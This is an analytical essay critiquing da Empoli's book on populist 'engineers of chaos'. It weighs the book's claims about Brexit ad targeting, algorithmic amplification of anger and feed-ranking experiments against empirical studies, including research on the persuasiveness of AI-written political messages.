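Da Empoli uses fox hunting to explain how a campaign can win from the extremes. In Ford's summary, animal lovers see a message that they should vote to leave because Europe does not protect animals properly, while hunters see a message that they should vote to leave if they want to go on hunting foxes, because Europe protects animals too much. Their votes count equally, and neither group sees the other's message.

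Da Empoli calls this centrifugal politics, the adding up of separately angered groups that he describes in his introduction. The name contrasts it with an older politics that pulled towards the centre, when everyone saw the same broadcast and a party had to sound moderate enough for the voter in the middle.

Da Empoli calls the result "quantum politics" in the closing chapter. Cicalese (2025), who reviewed the book for a geography course in Argentina, quotes the central passage. In the old "Newtonian" politics, voters were stable, and a party could roughly predict their behaviour from their class, religion or region. In quantum politics, nothing is stable and interactions matter more than fixed properties. Contradictory truths coexist because each observer sees a different reality, as people who once disagreed about the same facts now see different ones on their screens.

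This is poor physics, since quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions and observers who compare their results agree on them. It also clashes with the chapter on Cummings, where da Empoli cites the physicist Antonio Ereditato for the view that enough data now exists to apply laws to social behaviour much as applied physics does to matter. Voters cannot have become both more and less predictable. Perhaps he means that a campaign can predict individuals while the public loses sight of the whole, but he would need to say so.

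The fox-hunting example has a plainer problem, because leaving the EU could not have changed the ban on hunting foxes with dogs in England and Wales, which comes from a British law, the Hunting Act 2004. Facebook gave Vote Leave's actual adverts to the DCMS Committee (2018), which published them that July. The BBC's *Vote Leave's targeted Brexit ads released by Facebook* counted 1,433 different messages, some of them aimed at animal lovers. Bailiwick Express describes one advert showing a bullfighter with the slogan "Stop animal abuse", one protesting against shipments of whale meat, and one showing a polar bear with its cubs. Vote Leave also told tea drinkers that the EU wanted to "kill our cuppa". The campaign did target groups by their interests, often with silly claims, but all the animal adverts in these two accounts appeal to concern for animals, and neither account mentions one aimed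 at hunters.

Vote Leave did make one pair of conflicting promises. It told the country that leaving would bring immigration under control, and it told British South Asians, in a campaign to "save our curry houses", that leaving would make it easier to bring in chefs from their families' countries. Priti Patel, a government minister, launched that appeal in public, so politicians could evidently tell different groups different things without hiding the messages in Facebook feeds.

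Most people did not see the adverts about polar bears or curry houses. According to the Network for Media and Persuasive Communication, Bangor University, the Facebook adverts with the largest audiences were about the £350 million a week that Britain supposedly sent to the EU and could spend on the National Health Service, about Turkey and other countries joining, and about immigration. These adverts were emotional and often false, but they were also mass messages, and the health service is about as central a subject as British politics has. ITV News' *The NHS, immigration and Boris Johnson* (2018) reproduces an advert in Johnson's name which says that the British public "support immigration" but want the people they elect to control it. Cummings also kept Farage at a distance because Farage frightened middle-class voters. The campaign was still appealing to the centre, although da Empoli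 uses it to show that the centre no longer matters.

### Could the adverts have decided it?

Leave won by 1,269,501 votes. Each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 634,751 switchers would have reversed the result. Cummings has given two figures for the number of people targeted. In a remark quoted on an LSE blog he speaks of roughly 7 million, and in a paper quoted by The Canary of about 9 million "persuadables". Dividing the first number by each of these gives

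634,751 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 9.1%

634,751 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 7.1%

The adverts would have had to switch about one in every 11 to 14 recipients from Remain to Leave to decide the referendum on their own. If they instead brought out Leave supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, that share would double, because each extra voter changes the margin by one vote rather than two.

Measured effects are much smaller. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans, showing randomly chosen people political adverts, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average an advert moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Among 9 million people that would be 63,000 votes, a tenth of what was needed. The comparison is rough, because Vote Leave's targets saw many adverts, not one, and a referendum is closer to an American ballot measure than to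 a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero in American general elections, but that it did persuade voters in ballot measures, where they have no party label to guide them.

In evidence for a court case, reported by The Independent, the Oxford professor Philip Howard estimated that Vote Leave's illegal overspending had converted more than 800,000 voters. *Vote Leave hit with massive fine and police referral*, by Casalicchio, reports that the Electoral Commission did find that Vote Leave had overspent, by channelling some £675,000 to a smaller group, BeLeave, for adverts placed by the Canadian firm AggregateIQ. The Commission fined Vote Leave more than £60,000. But Howard's calculation started from 80 million Facebook users, more than the population of the country, and assumed that a tenth clicked and that a tenth of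 those changed their vote. Masters, in *Did Vote Leave's overspending win the referendum for Brexit?*, objected to every step. Breaking the spending limit was an offence whether or not it changed the result, and Howard's bad estimate made the case against Vote Leave look weaker than it was.

### What targeting adds

None of these figures measures the effect of microtargeting alone. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested many messages, used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, and then compared the tailored messages with simpler strategies. On average the tailored messages were at least 70% more persuasive. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied, and tailoring by more than one personal characteristic added nothing. If the same advantage applied to votes, it would raise 0.7 points to about 1.2, or some 107,000 of Vote Leave's 9 million.

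Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political adverts from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook and 26,000 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. They detected no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential adverts at their own supporters, often to ask for money, rather than at voters nobody else had noticed.

With artificial intelligence, a campaign no longer needs staff to write thousands of versions of a message. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's personal details. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more so than the rest. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring did help in live debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such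 as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that did not end evenly.

The largest test so far supports sceptics who doubt the value of tailoring messages, but not those who doubt that AI can persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and the most persuasive models made the most factual claims, many of which were wrong. Newer models may be more persuasive still. But da Empoli's engineers win by finding what privately angers each group, whereas in these conversations making many plausible claims worked better than tailoring the message to the listener.

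## Do algorithms spread anger? The book's evidence, later studies and its critics

The weak results for tailored adverts do not undermine da Empoli's main argument, which is about what a platform shows people when nobody has paid for an advert. He makes this argument in the "Waldo" chapter. In the *Black Mirror* episode, an American consultant says that Waldo, a blue bear played by a comedian, has no politics yet but could carry any message, anywhere in the world. Waldo narrowly loses his election, and a few years later his face is the emblem of a police state.

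### How anger reaches the screen

Da Empoli begins his explanation with an argument from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who published a political history of rage in 2006. In his account, the Church for centuries promised losers that they would be avenged in the next world. From the late nineteenth century left-wing parties took over as "banks of anger", which collected people's grievances and invested them in a long-term project rather than letting people waste them on riots. Then the Church played down the Last Judgement and the left accepted the market, so neither channelled people's anger any longer.

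Da Empoli writes that new employees at Facebook immediately learn about L6/7, the percentage of users who log in six days out of seven. He argues that accurate news and old classmates don't raise this figure enough, but that anger and conspiracy theories do. Conspiracy theories, in his account, tell frustrated people that somebody else is to blame. He borrows an example from the Italian writer Simone Lenzi about a blog discussion of shopkeepers who give the wrong change. Everyone taking part reported being cheated, nobody reported ever receiving too much, and they soon felt like an army.

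Ranking then shows this material to more people, and the engineers of chaos see that it spreads and supply more of it. Each step needs its own evidence, because anger could hold attention even if ranking made little difference, and ranking could spread anger without changing anyone's vote.

### Why he thinks hardship is not enough

Da Empoli doubts that the scale of the upheaval can be explained by voters' complaints about globalisation and about a multi-ethnic society that many of them find threatening. His reason is that the poorest people and those most exposed to immigration are often not the ones who vote for populists. He points out that Trump's voters in 2016 had higher incomes than Clinton's.

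This is true but proves less than he wants. In the exit polls, Clinton won voters with household incomes under $50,000 by about 53% to 41%, and Trump was narrowly ahead among the rest. But Black and Hispanic Americans are poorer on average and mostly vote Democratic, so the comparison partly measures race. In the same polls, the Republican margin among people earning under $30,000 had improved by 16 points since 2012.

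People may also vote based on the state of their town rather than their own pay. Jonathan Rothwell and Pablo Diego-Rosell (2016) found in Gallup surveys of 125,000 Americans that Trump's supporters earned fairly well and were not unusually exposed to trade or immigration, which supports da Empoli's argument. But those supporters also lived in places with worse health and poorer prospects for children. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that areas hit harder by Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections.

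His other example, that xenophobic parties do best where there are fewest immigrants, fits eastern Germany but not Austria, where Martin Halla and colleagues (2017) found that the far-right Freedom Party gained votes in the communities that immigrants moved into.

There is better evidence that the internet is one cause among several. Sergei Guriev and colleagues (2021) followed the spread of 3G mobile networks in 116 countries and found that, where the state didn't censor the web, confidence in government fell as coverage grew. In Europe, populist opposition parties also gained votes. This was partly because people with mobile internet became better informed about real corruption. In his chapter, da Empoli describes compulsive phone users and lonely adolescents but gives little attention to people angered by true things they learn online.

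### The chapter's evidence at its source

Da Empoli's best-known evidence is a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He reports that it found false information is 70% more likely to be shared on the internet, and that the truth takes six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) did find this, but they studied only Twitter, where they traced about 126,000 stories rated by fact-checkers, from 2006 to 2017. False stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise, fear and disgust, though anger was not among the emotions listed. Bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, so the researchers attributed the difference to people.

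It is also poor evidence about ranking. Twitter began to rank its main feed only in 2016, as *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* points out, so for most of the period users saw posts in order of time and false news won anyway. (Da Empoli says that the study confirms Mark Twain's remark about a lie travelling round the world while the truth puts on its shoes. There is no good evidence that Twain said it.)

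Hostility to opponents attracts attention. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, and found that each word referring to the other side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Anger alone does so less reliably. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) used the records of Upworthy, a website that had tested about 105,000 versions of its headlines on readers. Negative words brought more clicks, but when the researchers separated the emotions, sadness increased clicks and anger made no clear difference.

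For Germany, da Empoli cites a New York Times report on a study of more than 3,000 attacks on refugees by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. Because places with many Facebook users may differ from others in other ways, Müller and Schwarz looked at timing. When anti-refugee posts on the AfD's page increased, attacks rose more in places with heavier Facebook use, and this pattern largely disappeared in weeks when Facebook or the local internet failed. This is the strongest evidence in the chapter, but da Empoli reports only the correlation, which makes the evidence seem weaker than it is. The study shows that Facebook spread hatred to people who acted on it, though a chronological feed might have done the same.

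Da Empoli takes the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. He writes that YouTube designed the system to do this, but Chaslot's complaint was that YouTube designed it to maximise viewing time and that extreme videos did well as a result. The chapter's figure of 70% comes from YouTube and refers to time spent watching, presumably mostly music, football and the like.

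Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no sign that recommendations systematically led people to the far right. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) found that viewers of extremist channels were mostly people who already held resentful views and who arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. Their data dates from after January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would cut back on recommending videos such as those claiming the Earth is flat. Chaslot may have been right about the earlier system, but we can't tell from his account alone how many people it converted.

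Da Empoli moves from YouTube to Brazil, where Nando Moura, an amateur guitarist with three million subscribers, mixed songs with conspiracy theories, and the Free Brazil Movement produced videos in bulk. One of the movement's members, Kim Kataguiri, entered Congress at 22. The passage mistakenly describes the authorities distributing Zika vaccines in 2015, when none existed. Jair Bolsonaro's campaign is a bigger problem for the thesis. According to da Empoli, it bought thousands of telephone numbers and bombarded people with false news on WhatsApp, but WhatsApp shows messages in the order they arrive rather than ranking them. The Catalan independence activists he describes also organised their banned referendum without the help of a ranking system, using WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram.

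The yellow vests, who blocked French roundabouts from November 2018 in protest at fuel taxes, look like a clearer case of an algorithm spreading anger. On 24 October, a mechanic called Ghislain Coutard posted a video suggesting the vest as a symbol. More than five million people watched it, and three weeks later some 300,000 were on the streets. Da Empoli blames Facebook's "unbridled algorithm" for mixing their complaints with a forged presidential letter and claims of a Masonic plot. But he doesn't compare this with what people would have seen in an unranked group, where anyone can also post a forged letter. Pierre Boyer and colleagues (2020) mapped the movement's Facebook groups and road blocks, and found more of both where people drove long distances to work and where the government had just lowered the speed limit on country roads. Facebook helped the protesters find each other quickly,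 but that doesn't show it made them angry.

Da Empoli's claim that "all the studies" show social networks making conflict worse was untrue when he wrote it. Levi Boxell and colleagues had reported in 2017 that political polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among the over-65s, the group least likely to use the internet.

### Likes are not votes

Andy Wigmore, who worked for Leave.EU, the unofficial Brexit campaign close to Nigel Farage, described posts about the economy that got 3,000 or 4,000 likes and emotional posts that got 300,000 or 400,000. These figures are a campaigner's boasts, and even if they are accurate, a like may come from someone who decided how to vote years ago or who lives abroad.

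In Germany, Facebook interactions and votes diverged sharply. Da Empoli cites the analytics firm NewsWhip, which found that an AfD post drew on average five times as many interactions as one from the Christian Democrats. At the 2017 election, the AfD took 12.6% of the vote, while the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies took 32.9%. Interactions include angry comments from opponents and exclude people who never use Facebook. They also depend partly on the platform. As *Estimating ideology and polarization in European countries using Facebook data* points out, parties can choose what to post but not how the ranking system treats it.

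Popularity can still matter by changing what politicians post. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal later obtained an internal report from April 2019, in which Facebook's researchers described complaints from political parties in Poland. One party's staff estimated that they had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. This is close to what da Empoli describes, though he could not have known about the report when his book came out. The shift didn't require a gifted strategist, since an ordinary press office had made it after watching its numbers.

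### Experiments with the feed

The largest tests took place around the American election of 2020, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics change what consenting users saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, giving some a chronological feed for three months and leaving the rest with the usual feed ranked by algorithm. The chronological group spent less time on the platforms, as da Empoli would expect. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their hostility to the other party didn't measurably change.

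A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and a third, led by Brendan Nyhan, cut material from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither reduced polarisation. These results count against da Empoli because they test the step in his argument where a ranked feed changes what people feel.

Critics have raised two main objections. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment contained less misinformation than usual. In September 2020, the month the experiment began, Facebook also stopped counting the "angry" reaction as a reason to promote a post. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and had warned in their paper that another version of the algorithm might produce different ones.

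The other objection is that no participant was really cut off from ranking. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) observes that a chronological feed is still full of posts that friends found in their own ranked feeds and shared. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a survey of research on how opinions spread, notes that changing the feed alters how people interact, which a test on separate individuals will miss. These objections are sound, but they don't show that ranking changed anyone's feelings.

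For Twitter's own audit, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared users of the ranked feed with a random group the company had kept on a chronological one, nearly two million people in all. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the audit found no evidence that ranking favoured extreme groups. This fits the idea that platforms helped the right, but not da Empoli's account of centrifugal politics, in which the extremes should gain most. A smaller audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the system showed far-left participants about 22% more from their far-left friends, though with only 51 such participants the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

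The most direct test of whether ranking spreads anger is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users read posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. After reading the ranked posts, people thought worse of the other side. They didn't especially like the political posts the ranking picked for them, so clicks are a bad guide to what people want. Da Empoli is right that ranking increases anger in the feed, but more than half the political posts were angry even without it.

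Later experiments changed people's feeds and measured the effect on their opinions. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that moved posts expressing contempt for opponents or for democratic rules up or down in X's "For You" feed. About 1,250 Americans used it for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Those who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about two points more warmly on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it less warmly by a similar amount. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time.

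*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 users over the same election season and found that they reduced polarisation by only about 0.03 standard deviations. So the order of posts can affect hostility, but the effect would be hard to notice in any one person.

In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions. People who switched away from it did not move in the opposite direction. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. This may explain why turning off ranking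 on Facebook had so little effect, since by 2020 users had spent years choosing whom to follow with the algorithm's help.

This study is the best evidence so far that a feed can shift political opinions, though its results don't quite fit "rage plus the algorithm". The ranked feed made people more conservative, but neither switch changed how they felt about the opposing party. Elon Musk had bought the platform the year before.

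### What reviewers made of the book

Most published reviews, several of them from Latin America, are sympathetic summaries that rarely test the book's evidence. Ford calls the book indispensable for understanding how people now win power. Souza, who complained about the missing references, concedes that leaving them out may make the book easier to read, and he particularly praises the pages on Brazil's right-wing YouTubers. He adds that populist governments tend to serve financial capital at the expense of the workers who elected them, which da Empoli hardly considers.

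The sharpest Brazilian review is Jung's *As engrenagens do novo populismo* (2021). He thinks the book's breadth is its main strength, because it opens a debate about data and politics, and its main weakness, because it treats each country's history superficially. He also finds "quantum politics" more of an allegory than a valid concept. Yet he goes further than da Empoli on the main question. He writes that it has already been shown that data science can determine how people vote and so guarantee elections, though no experiment described here comes close to showing that.

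In Argentina, Cicalese defends the book as an essay, a form that can offer conjectures without following the strict methods of social science. But the local examples he adds weaken its argument more than he seems to intend. He argues that Javier Milei's insulting style grew out of television journalism before social networks reached a mass audience, and that the anger Milei used also came from comfortable middle classes with an old dislike of Peronism. If so, Milei's angry politics did not begin with algorithms or the abandoned poor.

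Lafraoui (2023), in *مهندسو الفوضى*, an essay for a journal of the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, praises da Empoli's storytelling and doesn't hold his years with Renzi against him. Lafraoui notes that da Empoli doesn't claim to explain the structural causes of populism and covers only its tools and the people behind the scenes. But Lafraoui takes the book's title rather literally and describes the strategists as graduates in subjects close to physics and mathematics, although Cummings studied history and Morisi studied philosophy.

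European criticism of this book is more limited. In Italy, Demichelis's *Giuliano Da Empoli e l’Intelligenza Autoritaria* (2025) admires da Empoli's *The Hour of the Predator* and quotes his admission that he wrote it more in images than in concepts. The "Waldo" chapter of *Les ingénieurs du chaos* already relies on an image in this way. The bear makes the argument easy to remember, but it also lets da Empoli move from Brazil to Germany to France as if the same mechanism were at work in all three.

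None of these reviewers complains that the book gives too much credit to a few clever men. Da Empoli gives them less credit than his title implies. In the "Waldo" chapter, he says the populists' real advantage lies in what they say rather than in their technology, since insults and fear spread further than dull debate. He also says that social networks do not naturally favour conspiracy theories.

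He says less about his own side. Liberties' *Europe’s New Court Intellectual* (2026) attacks his later books for dwelling on autocrats and technology billionaires while sparing the European leaders he associates with. The complaint partly applies to the 2019 essay too. Da Empoli accuses elites of spending 25 years forcing globalisation on voters in "horse doses", but he doesn't say in the chapter which governments did it or what they should have done instead.
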